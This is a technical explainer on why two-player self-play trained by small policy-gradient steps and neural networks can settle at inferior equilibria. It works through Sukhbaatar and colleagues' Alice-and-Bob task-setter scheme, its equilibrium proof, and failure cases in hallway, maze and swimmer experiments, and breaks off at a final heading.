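# Suboptimal equilibria in two-player self-play with small policy updates and neural networks

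## Self-play, equilibrium and learning by small steps

In self-play, a computer program trains with an opponent, partner or teacher that is also a program in training. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned this way in 1959, and self-play later produced programs that play Go, chess and poker better than human experts. Some self-play schemes come with a mathematical proof about where training ends, for example that the learner masters every task or answers every input safely. Such proofs usually assume that both programs reach an exact equilibrium, and that training can change a program's behaviour in one situation without changing it in any other. In practice, training takes small steps and nearly always adjusts a neural network, so neither assumption is guaranteed to hold.

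### Players, policies and equilibrium

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or "state". Each action brings a numerical reward, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount of 0.99, a reward t steps from now is multiplied by 0.99 to the power t.

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The term also has a wider sense, needed for the cases below, in which the data for one learned policy come from its interaction with another learned policy, whether or not the two are copies. The interaction can be adversarial, as in chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, or cooperative, with a shared reward. It can also consist of one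 policy, the task-setter, proposing tasks that another, the solver, attempts, as Alice and Bob do in the scheme in the next section. A single task, such as a start state paired with a target state, is called a challenge. The task-setter has coverage to the extent that it poses every possible challenge with non-negligible probability.

A small cooperative game is enough to define the remaining terms. Each player picks left or right without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the number in the matching cell of the payoff table.

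| | Player 2 picks left | Player 2 picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks left | 10 | 0 |
| Player 1 picks right | 0 | 5 |

A best response is the policy that does best against a fixed policy of the other player. Against a partner who always picks left, the best response is left (10 against 0); against a partner who always picks right, it is right (5 against 0). A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so that neither player can gain by any change of its own policy, large or small. Left-left is one. So is right-right, although it pays half as much, because a player who leaves it alone drops from 5 to 0. Right-right is therefore an inferior equilibrium: a true Nash equilibrium that is worse than another one in the same game. (There is a third equilibrium, in which each player picks left one time in three. Both actions then earn 3.33 on average and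 nobody has a reason to shift.)

### What a small step does

Policy gradient methods, the standard training rules here, make local updates, which change each player's policy slightly in the direction that raises that player's own reward, treating the other player as fixed. Let p and q be the probabilities with which players 1 and 2 pick left. The expected reward is 10pq + 5(1 − p)(1 − q), and its derivative with respect to p is 15q − 5. If both players start at 0.5, the derivative is +2.5, and both move towards left and end with a reward of 10. If both start at 0.2, the derivative is −2. With a step size of 0.01, each probability falls from 0.2 to 0.18, which makes left even worse for the other player. Every step raises the reward, but the players converge to right-right and stay there.

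Most games have many situations. For a tabular policy, meaning one with a separate, freely adjustable entry for every action in every situation, the derivative has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi(a\mid s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\; Q(s,a)$$

J is the player's expected discounted reward, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and γ is the discount factor. Q(s, a) is the action's value, meaning the expected discounted reward from taking a in s and then following the current policies. The remaining factor, d(s), is the visitation probability, or how often s occurs under the current policies, with later visits discounted. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula for a single learner. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) extends it to several learners, where Q averages over the other players'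 actions and d depends on everyone's policy. One player's behaviour therefore affects which of the other player's mistakes get corrected.

This weighting takes effect even if d(s) is never computed. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the learner averages over the situations it meets, and it meets them with frequencies d(s).

An example shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose a situation opens every episode and does not recur. It has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the policy starts at fifty-fifty. The factor d(s)/(1 − γ) is the expected discounted number of visits, here 1. With a step size of 0.1, each update moves 0.05 of probability to the good action (the step size times half the difference in derivatives, since the two probabilities must sum to one), so its probability reaches 1 after ten updates. If the same situation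 opens only one episode in a million, each update moves 0.00000005, and the same change takes ten million updates. If the situation never occurs, the derivative is zero and the policy stays at fifty-fifty, however much worse the bad action is.

The effect can be far more extreme than one in a million. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of situations in which only the far end gives a reward and one action out of four leads towards it. For a chain of 602 situations and a policy that picks the right action less than a quarter of the time, they show that the gradient is smaller than 10 to the power −71, while the policy falls short of the best one by about 75 times the reward for a single step at the goal. This holds even for exact gradients, which have no sampling noise. A small gradient can therefore mean either that a policy is nearly optimal or that it seldom reaches the reward.

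Most programs also store a score for each action and convert the scores into probabilities with a softmax function. The derivative with respect to an action's score then includes the action's current probability as an extra factor. An action whose probability is near zero therefore gets almost no correction, even in a situation that occurs all the time.

### Tables and shared parameters

No table could hold an entry for every Go position or every sentence, so practical policies use function approximation. A limited set of shared parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, produces the probabilities for all situations. Because the parameters are shared, changing the policy in one situation also changes it in others.

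*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) reduces this to two situations and two actions. Action A is right in situation 1 and action B is right in situation 2. Each situation has its own parameter, and a shared parameter tilts the policy towards A in both. Suppose the player is right 10% of the time in situation 1 and 50% of the time in situation 2. Without the shared parameter, the paper's equations have both figures rising, at rates of 0.0081 and 0.0625 per unit of training time. With it, situation 2 improves faster, at 0.1025, and situation 1 gets worse, at −0.0063, because the stronger signal from situation 2 pushes the shared parameter towards B. Situation 1 recovers only once situation 2 is nearly solved, and by then the player chooses A in situation 1 so rarely that learning is very slow. In the paper's simulations, a fifth of the runs crossed an extremely flat plateau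 of this kind. Using a table, or a separate network for each situation, removed the problem.

The player in that example eventually reaches the perfect policy because it is the only stable resting point. With shared parameters, training can also get stuck permanently at a worse policy. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies a single decision among four actions worth 9, 8, 7 and 6. With a table, which gives each action its own score, softmax policy gradient always approaches 9. In one of the paper's examples, two shared parameters, x and y, set the four scores: −2y for the best action, y for the second best, −x for the third and 2x for the worst. From the paper's starting point, training climbs to 8 and stops. To get from 8 to 9, y must go from positive to negative. At y = 0 the policy has to put some probability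 on the poorer actions, so it earns less than 7.7 whatever x is. Small steps that only increase the expected reward therefore can't get from 8 to 9.

This does not show that failure is typical. When Mei and colleagues swapped the parameters' effects on two of the actions, the same method reached 9. They prove that it succeeds whenever the shared parameters can rank the actions in the right order and meet one further condition. In *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026) prove fast convergence for a single learner with a similar kind of policy, given a bonus for randomness and features that can represent the action values. These conditions on the representation are hard to check for a large neural network.

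Language models show the same interference at scale. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 256 hard mathematics problems, with and without 256 easy ones. Adding the easy problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but performance on the hard ones then levelled off lower than when the model trained on them alone. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a related pattern in which average accuracy tends to rise during training while the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts falls.

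### Four outcomes

Two learners that follow their gradients can end up in several places other than the equilibrium that a proof has in mind.

The learners can settle at an inferior equilibrium, as the pair that started at 0.2 did. Tabular policies or exact gradients would not have prevented this, because right-right is a Nash equilibrium. A proof that covers every Nash equilibrium still applies to this outcome, unlike a proof about only the best one.

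Learning can also settle at a local equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, define a local equilibrium as a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by a small change of its own, though a large change might help. In the four-action trap, for example, a player stuck at 8 could get 9, but only by a large change. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, prove that such points exist in cooperative games by constructing a reward with a low peak and a high peak along one player's parameter. They cannot occur in the left-right game, because the reward is linear in each player's own probability, so if a large change helps, a small change in the same direction helps too. *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows that they also cannot occur in any tabular game in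 which every situation occurs with positive probability. A stationary point, where neither player's gradient gives a direction of improvement, is a weaker notion than a local equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues construct games in which learning settles at stationary points that are not local equilibria.

Training may stall because the situations that matter never come up. Convergence proofs usually assume that every situation occurs, but this assumption is easy to break. Qu and colleagues describe a case in which the training rule has the model attempt a problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all attempts fail, every difference is zero, so the update for that problem is zero. On one widely used set of mathematics problems, a small language model found a correct answer to fewer than half within 32 attempts each. In self-play, the other player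 can also remove the training signal, since a solver gets no correction on challenges that the task-setter never poses.

Finally, the learners may never converge. In matching pennies, player 1 wins a point if two coins match and player 2 wins it if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time. If x and y are the amounts by which player 1's and player 2's probabilities of heads exceed one half, player 1's gradient is 4y and player 2's is −4x, so their strategies circle the equilibrium instead of approaching it. With a step size of 0.05, each simultaneous step also increases the distance from the equilibrium by about 2%, until the probabilities reach their limits. *Agentic Markets* (2025) plots this outward spiral. *On the Geometry of Games and their Solvers* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which gradient dynamics tend to converge where the players' interests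 coincide and can cycle where they conflict.

When policies circle during self-play, their average over the run can still be close to the equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) follows matching pennies under fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies. The players' choices never settle, yet after 20,000 steps each had played heads 50.25% of the time, close to the equilibrium value of 50%. The final policy was not close to the equilibrium, which is a good reason to distrust the last saved checkpoint of a zero-sum run.

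### Equilibrium and a flat training curve

In a proof, an equilibrium means that no player could do better by switching to another policy. "Training stopped improving" means only that the average reward against the current opponent, in the situations that currently arise, has stopped rising. That reward can be flat on one of the plateaus that Schaul and colleagues describe while learning is still under way. In a zero-sum game between equal copies, it is flat from start to finish, because the average result is a draw whether the copies are improving, cycling or stuck.

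A better test is to freeze one player and search for a best response to it. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, points out that freezing a player turns the game into an ordinary one-learner problem, so any standard training method can be used for the search. Finding a better policy shows that the pair was not an equilibrium, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that it was, because the search also learns by small steps and can get stuck in the same ways.

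Even a successful test does not show that the solver can handle every situation. In practice people settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than some small amount ε by changing its policy alone. If a situation opens one episode in a million, with at most 1 point at stake, a solver can fail there completely and still score within 0.000001 of a best response on average. If a situation never occurs, the solver can do anything there and still be playing an exact best response. A proof that the solver masters everything therefore has to rely on the task-setter's incentives: if the solver fails some challenge, the task-setter would gain by posing it, so a pair in which the task-setter leaves it out is not an equilibrium. With a softmax policy, though, the task-setter's gradient towards that challenge shrinks with the probability of posing it, so it is close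 to zero when the challenge is almost never posed, which is the case where the argument depends on it.

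## Alice and Bob: a guarantee proved for tables and how it fails

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2017) gives a proof that relies on the task-setter's incentives in this way. Alice sets tasks and Bob solves them. The paper proves that at equilibrium Bob can get from any state to any other in the fewest possible steps. An appendix explains why Bob may never learn to do this when training uses small policy updates.

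### The game

Alice and Bob take turns controlling the same body, such as a simulated robot. Alice starts in a state s₀, takes some actions, and chooses "stop" in a state s_T. Bob then takes control. In the repeat version, the environment resets to s₀ and Bob has to reach s_T. In the reverse version, Bob starts from s_T and has to return to s₀. Alice doesn't need a language for describing tasks, because she sets a task by doing it. In the repeat version, this also keeps her from setting an impossible one.

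Neither version needs a reward from outside the game, so the two policies can play as many rounds as the computing budget allows. Bob's policy is then the starting point for learning another task where rewards are scarce.

Inside the game, the rewards depend only on time. If Alice takes t_A steps before she stops and Bob takes t_B steps to finish, they receive

$$R_B = -t_B, \qquad R_A = \max(0,\; t_B - t_A).$$

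If Bob fails, his time counts as the maximum allowed, t_Max.

Bob earns more the faster he finishes. Alice earns more the longer Bob takes and the less time she takes herself. Suppose the limit is 30 steps and Bob can reach only states within two steps of the start. A state two steps away earns Alice 2 − 2 = 0. A state three steps away earns her 30 − 3 = 27, and one ten steps away earns her only 20. Her best choice is therefore the nearest state that Bob can't reach. Once he learns to reach it in three steps, it earns her nothing, and her best choice becomes a state four steps away, which earns her 26. The authors expect this to produce a curriculum in which each new task is only slightly harder than what Bob can already do, without anyone having to design it.

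Alice's reward never goes below zero, even when Bob is much faster than she was. This matters for the proof because it means Alice earns 0 whatever she does if Bob completes every challenge in the fewest possible steps.

### The claim and its proof

Call Bob "fast" on a challenge if he completes it in the smallest possible number of steps on average. The claim is that whenever Alice and Bob are at a Nash equilibrium, Bob is fast on every challenge. It rests on these assumptions:

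- The environment has a finite number of states, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action.
- Both policies are tables. Bob's table has a separate entry for every combination of current state and target, and Alice's has one for every combination of current state and start.
- The environment resets, or else every trip takes exactly as long in one direction as in the other.
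- Alice can start in any state with some positive probability.
- Moves have no randomness in them. The authors mention this only in passing, but the argument needs it.

The proof begins with a policy, π_fast, that is fast on every challenge. Such a policy exists because Bob's table has separate entries for each target, so being quick to reach one target doesn't make him slower to reach another. Suppose Alice and Bob are at an equilibrium where Bob is not fast on some challenge. Either Alice sometimes poses that challenge or she never does.

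If Alice sometimes poses this challenge, Bob can raise his average reward by switching to π_fast, which takes less time on this challenge and no more on any other. But no such improvement can exist at an equilibrium. The proof uses Bob's table here, because a table lets him correct the entries for one target without changing his behaviour on the others.

If Alice never poses the task of getting from s₀ to s_T, she can improve her own policy. Say the two states are five steps apart and Bob takes nine. The first half of the proof showed that Bob is fast on every task Alice does pose, so he is never slower than she was, and she earns 0. If she instead walks straight to s_T and stops there, she earns 9 − 5 = 4 in every episode that starts at s₀. The pair was therefore not an equilibrium.

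This second half of the proof requires a large change to Alice's policy. She goes from never posing the challenge to posing it every time, so her entries for all the states along the way, and for the stop at the end, must change at once. This half also relies on her policy being a table, because her new walk from s₀ must not change her walks from other starting points.

Randomness breaks this half of the argument because Alice may then earn more than 0 against a perfect Bob. Suppose moving to a neighbouring cell works only half the time, and Alice keeps trying until it works and then stops. She sometimes needs fewer tries than Bob, so she earns two thirds of a step per episode on average even though Bob plays perfectly. She then has no reason to switch to another challenge on which Bob wastes only half a step, so Bob can remain slow on that other challenge at an exact equilibrium.

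The proof doesn't cover how Alice would find the task that Bob fails. But slides by Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus under the same title give the argument in everyday language, which makes it sound like a description of training. A later guarantee for language models trained as attacker and defender has the same two parts, with unsafe answers in place of slow ones.

The equilibrium also doesn't constrain Alice's policy. When Bob is fast everywhere, all her policies earn 0, so all of them are best responses, including one that poses the same challenge forever. This does no harm if Bob's policy is a table, because his entries for the other challenges don't change. But practice on one challenge can change what a neural network does on the others, and Alice's reward may not reflect that change if she has stopped posing them.

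### A hallway where the scheme works

The first experiment in the paper meets the assumptions of the proof, except that the players learn by policy gradient and so change their policies only slightly with each update. The environment is a hallway of 25 cells in a row. A player can move left, move right or stop, and has at most 30 steps. Each policy is a table of 25 × 25 × 3 = 1,875 probabilities. Alice and Bob trained on the reverse game, and the measure of success was how often Bob could travel from one random cell to another and stop there in time.

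They compared this with three other ways of training Bob. Plain policy gradient on random pairs of cells, with no Alice, learned slowly because it rarely succeeded. Two random cells are between eight and nine cells apart on average, and a policy that picks evenly among the three actions makes at least eight moves before stopping only 4% of the time. Those moves must also go in the right direction. An untrained Alice also stops early, after two moves on average, so her first challenges are only a cell or two long and Bob can complete them by luck.

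The second comparison used an Alice who moved at random for all 30 steps. She helped Bob at the beginning but later held him back, because a random walk of 30 steps typically ends about five cells from where it began, so he never saw a long trip. The third method dropped Alice and gave Bob a bonus for visiting cells he had seldom visited. It did about as well as self-play in the end, although the size of the bonus had been chosen from eleven values to suit this task.

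Training with a learned Alice clearly worked better than training with a random Alice or with no Alice. This is good evidence for the curriculum but weaker evidence for the theorem, because the longest trip in the hallway is 24 cells and Bob has 30 steps, so he can succeed on most trips without being fast.

There is also a reason to expect small policy updates to work in a hallway. Suppose Bob has just mastered every trip of up to five cells. The shortest trip that still earns Alice a reward is then six cells long. Alice still often goes to the fifth cell, because until recently she earned her reward by stopping there. To set Bob a six-cell trip, she only has to change one choice and move on from the fifth cell instead of stopping.

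### Challenges that Alice never poses

In the appendix, Sukhbaatar and colleagues redo the proof assuming that each player can make only small changes to its policy. They still assume tabular policies, finite states and resets. Bob's half of the argument still holds, so he is fast on the challenges that Alice sometimes poses. But Alice's half fails, and they write that "there is no guarantee that Alice will cover all possible challenges".

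They don't work out a case, but a simple one is easy to invent. Imagine a side passage off Alice's usual route. To get to the end of it she has to make k unusual choices in a row, and she currently makes each of them with probability e. Bob is already fast on every challenge that ends sooner, so stopping earlier earns her nothing. At the end of the passage Bob is lost, and posing that challenge would earn her some amount G. Her expected reward from the passage, and its derivative with respect to the probability of any one of the choices, are

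$$J = G\,e^{k}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial e_i} = G\,e^{k-1}.$$

If k is 1, the derivative is G even when e is 0, so Alice starts moving towards the challenge immediately. This is the case in the hallway. If k is 2 or more and e is 0, the derivative is zero, because entering the passage gains Alice nothing if she never continues to the end, and what she would do further in has no effect if she never enters.

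An e slightly above 0 doesn't help much. If k = 3, e = 0.01 and G = 27 (Bob's 30 steps minus Alice's three), Alice poses the challenge once in a million episodes, and the derivative is 0.0027. With only one choice to learn, it would be 27. A softmax policy multiplies the derivative by the current probability once more. If a single score controls each choice and the step size is 0.1, Alice needs about 127,000 updates to raise each of the three probabilities to one half, compared with about 40 if she had only one choice to learn.

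Those figures are for exact gradients. If Alice instead learns from sampled episodes, she gets no signal from the end of the passage until she first reaches it, which takes a million episodes on average.

Even at e = 0, Alice can gain by changing all three choices slightly at once. Raising each from 0 to 0.1 would earn her 0.027 per episode. The pair of policies is therefore a stationary point but not, strictly, a local equilibrium. Alice misses the improvement because the gradient measures the effect of changing each choice alone, and changing one alone gains her nothing. A different search method could find it. Agarwal and colleagues similarly note that algorithms that deliberately seek out poorly known states can solve their long chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length.

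The surviving half of the guarantee also needs a condition that the appendix leaves out. Even if Alice poses a challenge every time, Bob may not find the fast route through small policy updates. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) describes a row of states in which a single learner always starts at the left end. The penalty per period is 1 at the left end, 2 at every state in between, and 0 at the right end. With a long enough horizon, it is best to walk right. But for a learner who always goes left, any small tendency to go right only leads to the neighboring state, where the penalty is higher, and then back. Always going left is therefore a local optimum, even with a table and exact gradients.

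Bob can end up in the same situation. Suppose he reaches Alice's target by a ten-step detour, although there is a three-step shortcut, and he would turn back at every cell along the shortcut. If he tries the shortcut's first step with probability 0.01 and changes nothing else, he loses 0.02 steps on average, because each try adds one step out and one back. If he also makes each of the other two choices with probability 0.01, he completes the shortcut about once in a million attempts, and saving seven steps that rarely is far too little to make up for the loss.

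One way to rule this out is to let episodes begin in any situation. Agarwal and colleagues prove that softmax gradient ascent on a table approaches the best policy if every situation has a positive probability of starting an episode. They leave open what happens if some situations have zero probability of starting one. Their setting has discounted rewards and no time limit, so the result applies to this game only by analogy, but it is informative about both players.

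A situation for Bob is a current state together with a target, and his turn always begins in a situation that Alice has set as a challenge. For him, the theorem's condition is therefore that Alice's challenges cover his possible situations. Alice can't meet the condition, because a situation for her is a current state together with a start, and no episode begins with her already partway through a walk. The assumption that she can start in any state is enough for the equilibrium proof, but it doesn't guarantee that she ever reaches the middle of a particular walk.

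Even where the theorem applies, it only describes what happens in the limit. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reviews a result that softmax policy gradient can take exponential time, or worse, to bring the shortfall down to a constant. The cause, as in the side passage, is a good action whose probability has come close to zero. A known remedy is a penalty that grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. The version that Agarwal and colleagues analyse applies equally in every situation, including those that never occur, and reduces the time to a polynomial. But the polynomial includes a factor for how well the starting situations cover those that the best policy visits, and that factor is infinite if the best policy visits any situation that is never a starting point. The penalty also requires a list of all the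 situations, which is possible for 25 cells but not for most problems that call for a neural network.

### Players with shared parameters

Sukhbaatar and colleagues write that they can't make any guarantees when function approximation replaces tables. This includes the first half of the proof, which shows that Bob is fast on every challenge Alice poses. In a second invented example, that half fails at an exact Nash equilibrium, even though large policy changes are allowed and Alice's coverage is perfect.

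Bob stands between a left target and a right target. Alice always takes one step to the target she chooses, and Bob then starts from the middle. If he steps toward her target, he finishes in 1 step. If he steps the other way, he fails and his time counts as 10. Bob's policy has a single parameter, p, which is his probability of going right whatever the target is. His times are as follows:

| | Bob goes right | Bob goes left |
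|---|---|---|
| Target on the right | 1 | 10 |
| Target on the left | 10 | 1 |

If Alice chooses the right-hand target with probability q, Bob's average time is

$$t_B = 1 + 9p + 9q - 18pq,$$

and Alice earns one less than this. If q is above one half, Bob does best by always going right, and then Alice does best by always choosing left. The same happens in the other direction, so neither player can settle on one side, and the only equilibrium is p = q = ½. Bob takes 5.5 steps on average where a table would take 1, and Alice earns 4.5 where the theorem has her earning 0.

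Alice poses each of the two possible challenges half the time, so she neglects neither. Bob is slow on both because he can't improve on one without getting worse on the other. The proof's replacement policy, π_fast, isn't available to him.

Gradient steps won't even bring the players to this equilibrium. The game is matching pennies with larger stakes, so p and q spiral away from one half. Bob might be excellent at going right and hopeless at going left at one moment, and the reverse a little later.

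Nobody would really give Bob a single parameter, and a network that takes the target as an input can easily represent the fast policy in this example. Unfortunately, being able to represent the best policy is not enough to make small steps find it. Bhandari and Russo have a neat example with one learner and two states, left and right. Staying on the left costs 1 per period, staying on the right costs nothing, and crossing in either direction costs 2. A single parameter θ sets the probability of choosing right in both states. The best policy is θ = 1, so the learner can represent it. Over a long horizon the average cost per period works out to

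$$1 + 2\theta - 3\theta^2,$$

which rises from 1 at θ = 0 to 4/3 at θ = 1/3 and only then falls to 0 at θ = 1. A learner that starts below one third therefore drifts to θ = 0 and pays 1 per period for good.

A richer representation may not fix this. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) studies a single choice among three actions worth 12, 8 and 4. Two shared parameters set the actions' scores, and one setting reproduces the three values exactly, so the representation has no error. Yet from at least one starting point, gradient ascent with exact gradients fails to converge to the action worth 12, whatever the step size. In a companion example with values of 12, 8 and 3 and different features, the representation also has no error, but gradient ascent with a suitable step size converges to the best action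 from every starting point. We therefore can't tell whether training will find π_fast just from knowing that Bob's network is large enough to represent it.

For a single learner, Bhandari and Russo identify a condition on the policy class that, together with an exploratory choice of starting states and some technical conditions, ensures that every stationary point is a global optimum. If any policy in the class is changed to take, in every state, the action that would be best if the old policy took over afterwards, the new policy must also be in the class. Tables meet this condition, but the paper's two-state example fails it because the improved version of "always go left" is "stay where you are", which a single parameter can't express.

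If a class passes the test only up to an error ε, they bound the shortfall at any stationary point by

$$\frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where κ is at most one divided by the probability of the rarest starting situation. For Bob, the starting situations are Alice's challenges. If she poses the rarest one once in a million episodes and the discount is 0.99, the best that this general formula promises is a shortfall of at most 100 million times ε. A bound is not a prediction, and Bob may do much better than that. But the formula does show how poor coverage by Alice can weaken a guarantee about Bob's network.

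The two invented examples also make each other worse. In the side passage, Alice earned nothing on her usual route, so exploring cost her nothing. Suppose instead that the usual route leads to the two-target game and earns her 4.5 per episode, which Bob's limited policy can never take away. If she turns into the passage with probability e and makes the two later choices with the same probability, her reward is

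$$4.5\,(1-e) + 27\,e^3.$$

This is below 4.5 until e passes about 0.41. Small changes now make her worse off, even when she makes all of them together, so she is at a true local optimum. However, posing the neglected challenge every time would earn her 27.

The usual way to keep a policy exploring is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for randomness, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues used in their neural-network experiments. In the original side passage, where Alice earns 0 either way, even a small bonus would eventually push e towards one half. It would not work here with the settings from their grid-world experiments, which multiplied the game's rewards by 0.1 and gave the bonus a weight of 0.003. The bonus and the lost reward would then balance at an e of roughly 10⁻⁶⁵. A larger bonus would make Alice explore more, but it would also make her act more randomly everywhere else.

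### When the way back is longer

The third failure in the appendix can arise in the reverse game when some trips take longer to undo than to make, even without small steps or shared parameters. Alice may then find a challenge with so large a gap between the two times that it is always her best choice, however well Bob does it.

Suppose Alice starts at the top of a slope. She can slide down in 1 step, but the fastest way back up takes 20, so she earns 19 even if Bob climbs perfectly. A level corridor also leads from the top to a room three steps away, and the time limit is 30. While Bob can't find his way back from the room, that challenge earns Alice 27, so she poses it and he learns. Her reward falls as he gets faster. Once he needs fewer than 22 steps, the room earns her less than 19, and the slope becomes her best choice. She then has no reason to go back to the room, and Bob can keep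 taking 21 steps for a three-step trip.

This is an exact Nash equilibrium. Alice can't gain by any change, large or small, and neither can Bob, since the room never comes up. In another equilibrium, Bob is fast on both challenges, but the rewards are the same, 19 for Alice and −20 for Bob. The reward curves from training would also look identical, and only a separate test of Bob on the room would distinguish the two equilibria.

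Resets remove the problem. In the repeat version, Bob also starts at the top and slides down in 1 step, so Alice gains nothing from the slope. This is evidently why the experiments on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car has to build up momentum to get out of a valley, used only the repeat version, since rolling back down is far easier than climbing. The experiments with a simulated swimming worm used the reverse version even though the task is not strictly reversible, and Alice mostly taught Bob to swim in one direction. In a maze task from *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Bob still failed from more than 40% of the starting positions. Neither the worm result nor the maze result by itself shows which of the three failures was responsible.

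### More than one Alice

Sukhbaatar and colleagues attribute the coverage problem to Alice's objective. Her reward is averaged over episodes, so she does best by finding the single highest-reward challenge and has no reason to look for others. They suggest training several Alices with a penalty for behaving alike or, more generally, giving Alice an objective that favours variety. Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022), in *It Takes Four to Tango*, later built a similar game with two task-setters, two solvers and an entropy term that spreads the goals more widely. They also aim to keep the solvers from forgetting goals they have already mastered, a risk for any Bob with shared parameters.

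A reward for variety would help with the slope, because Alice would keep returning to the room after it had stopped being her best choice. It may also help with the side passage, if the reward is large enough to draw her in and she gets some credit for going part of the way. It would not help in the two-target game, because Alice already divides her challenges evenly there, and as long as she does, Bob averages 5.5 steps whatever p he picks.

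## When the task-setter gets stuck: a maze, a swimmer and a robot arm

In most of their experiments, Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave Alice and Bob neural networks, which the equilibrium proof does not cover. Bob often learned useful things, but Alice could settle on a narrow set of challenges. Researchers reported this problem several times between 2017 and 2022, disagreed about its cause and tried to fix it.

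### A swimmer with a preferred direction

The swimmer is a simulated worm with two flexible joints that moves through a viscous fluid in two dimensions. In the target task, it earns a point for each green apple it eats and loses one for each red bomb it touches. Self-play has no apples or bombs. Alice swims somewhere and stops, and Bob has to swim back.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues plotted where Alice handed over to Bob at several stages of one training run. The hand-over points shifted as Bob learned to solve her tasks, so she was adapting to him. But she had a preferred direction, and the researchers conclude that she was mostly teaching Bob to move that way.

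The results on the apple task don't show this. With self-play, the worm started earning reward earlier than it did with VIME and SimHash, two leading exploration methods of the time, and it ended at about the same level as SimHash. Without self-play, a basic policy gradient method failed completely. Presumably the hard part is learning to swim at all, even in one direction, and the worm can then learn to steer by practicing with the apples. So self-play can prepare an agent well for another task even when it falls far short of the theorem's guarantee.

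### A maze with one goal

In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues tried the scheme on a task where poor coverage lowers the score. A point mass, a dot that can be pushed around, has to get within 30 cm of a fixed goal at the end of a G-shaped maze. The policy should succeed from every position in the maze. Alice starts at the goal, moves away and stops, and Bob has to get back to the goal from there. Each challenge is therefore a starting position, and good coverage means that Alice stops all over the maze.

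Bob at first learned faster than a policy that practised from random positions, but he never learned to reach the goal from more than 40% of the starting positions.

The form of Alice's policy is part of the explanation. In the hallway, her table could hold any mix of probabilities. In the maze, her movements are continuous, and her network gives the centre and width of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) from which the program draws each movement. If left and right are equally good and a wall lies straight ahead, a table would let Alice split her moves evenly between the two sides. Because a bell curve has only one peak, she must either favour one side or waste many moves on the wall. Florensa and colleagues found that Alice tended to end up moving in a single direction.

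The swimmer suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Sukhbaatar and colleagues divided each joint's range into nine bins with separate probabilities, so Alice's policy could have had several peaks. It still favored one direction, and her reward did not encourage more variety.

The maze also shows that practising evenly across positions may not be enough for a neural network. The policy that practised from random positions had no Alice who could neglect parts of the maze, but its results still varied widely between runs because in some runs it learned to reach the goal from only one side. Early in training, few attempts succeed, and all the successes in a batch may come from the same side. Because the network uses the same parameters for every position, the update then teaches it to move in the direction that worked from that side, wherever it is.

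Florensa and colleagues' own method uses short random walks instead of Alice to find new starting positions. The first walks start at the goal, and later ones start from positions where the policy succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time. The method also mixes in earlier positions so that the policy keeps succeeding from them. It worked much better in the maze, but it needs a simulator that can place the point mass anywhere.

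### A Bob whose skill the experimenters set by hand

Florensa and colleagues also suspected that Alice's reward, which is zero whenever Bob gets back faster than she went out, was part of the problem. To study the reward separately, they replaced Bob with a formula. This synthetic Bob can return from any point within a certain radius of the goal, in a time equal to the distance divided by his speed, and fails from any point farther away.

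Alice began with a random policy and trained in the usual way. After ten iterations, she was stopping just outside Bob's radius, where her reward is highest. Every point around the edge of the circle would have given her the same reward, but she stopped in only one small patch.

The experimenters then enlarged the radius, as if Bob had learned to return from further away. Alice's patch was now inside the circle. Bob could return from it faster than she could reach it, so her reward was zero. It was also zero everywhere else she went, so she had no signal to learn from and kept stopping in the same patch.

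This result depends on how far Bob's range grows before Alice has time to respond, compared with how much her own behaviour varies. In an invented example, the time limit is 500 steps, Bob's radius is 1 m, and Alice stops about 1.1 m away after 11 steps, which earns her 500 − 11 = 489. If the radius then grows to 2 m and Bob gets back from her usual spot in 10 steps, she earns max(0, 10 − 11) = 0. She could earn 479 by walking 2.1 m, but if her stopping distance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, she will get past 2 m about once in 10¹⁹ episodes. If the radius had grown only to 1.2 m, she would still get past it in 16% of episodes and earn almost 490 each time, so she would soon learn to stop farther away.

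Florensa and colleagues considered making Alice's behaviour more variable, or resetting her to a random policy when she gets stuck. They expected either change to work in the simple test but not in a real task, where she may need a long and skilful sequence of actions to do anything Bob can't. A random policy would be unlikely to find such a sequence.

### Does Bob really jump ahead?

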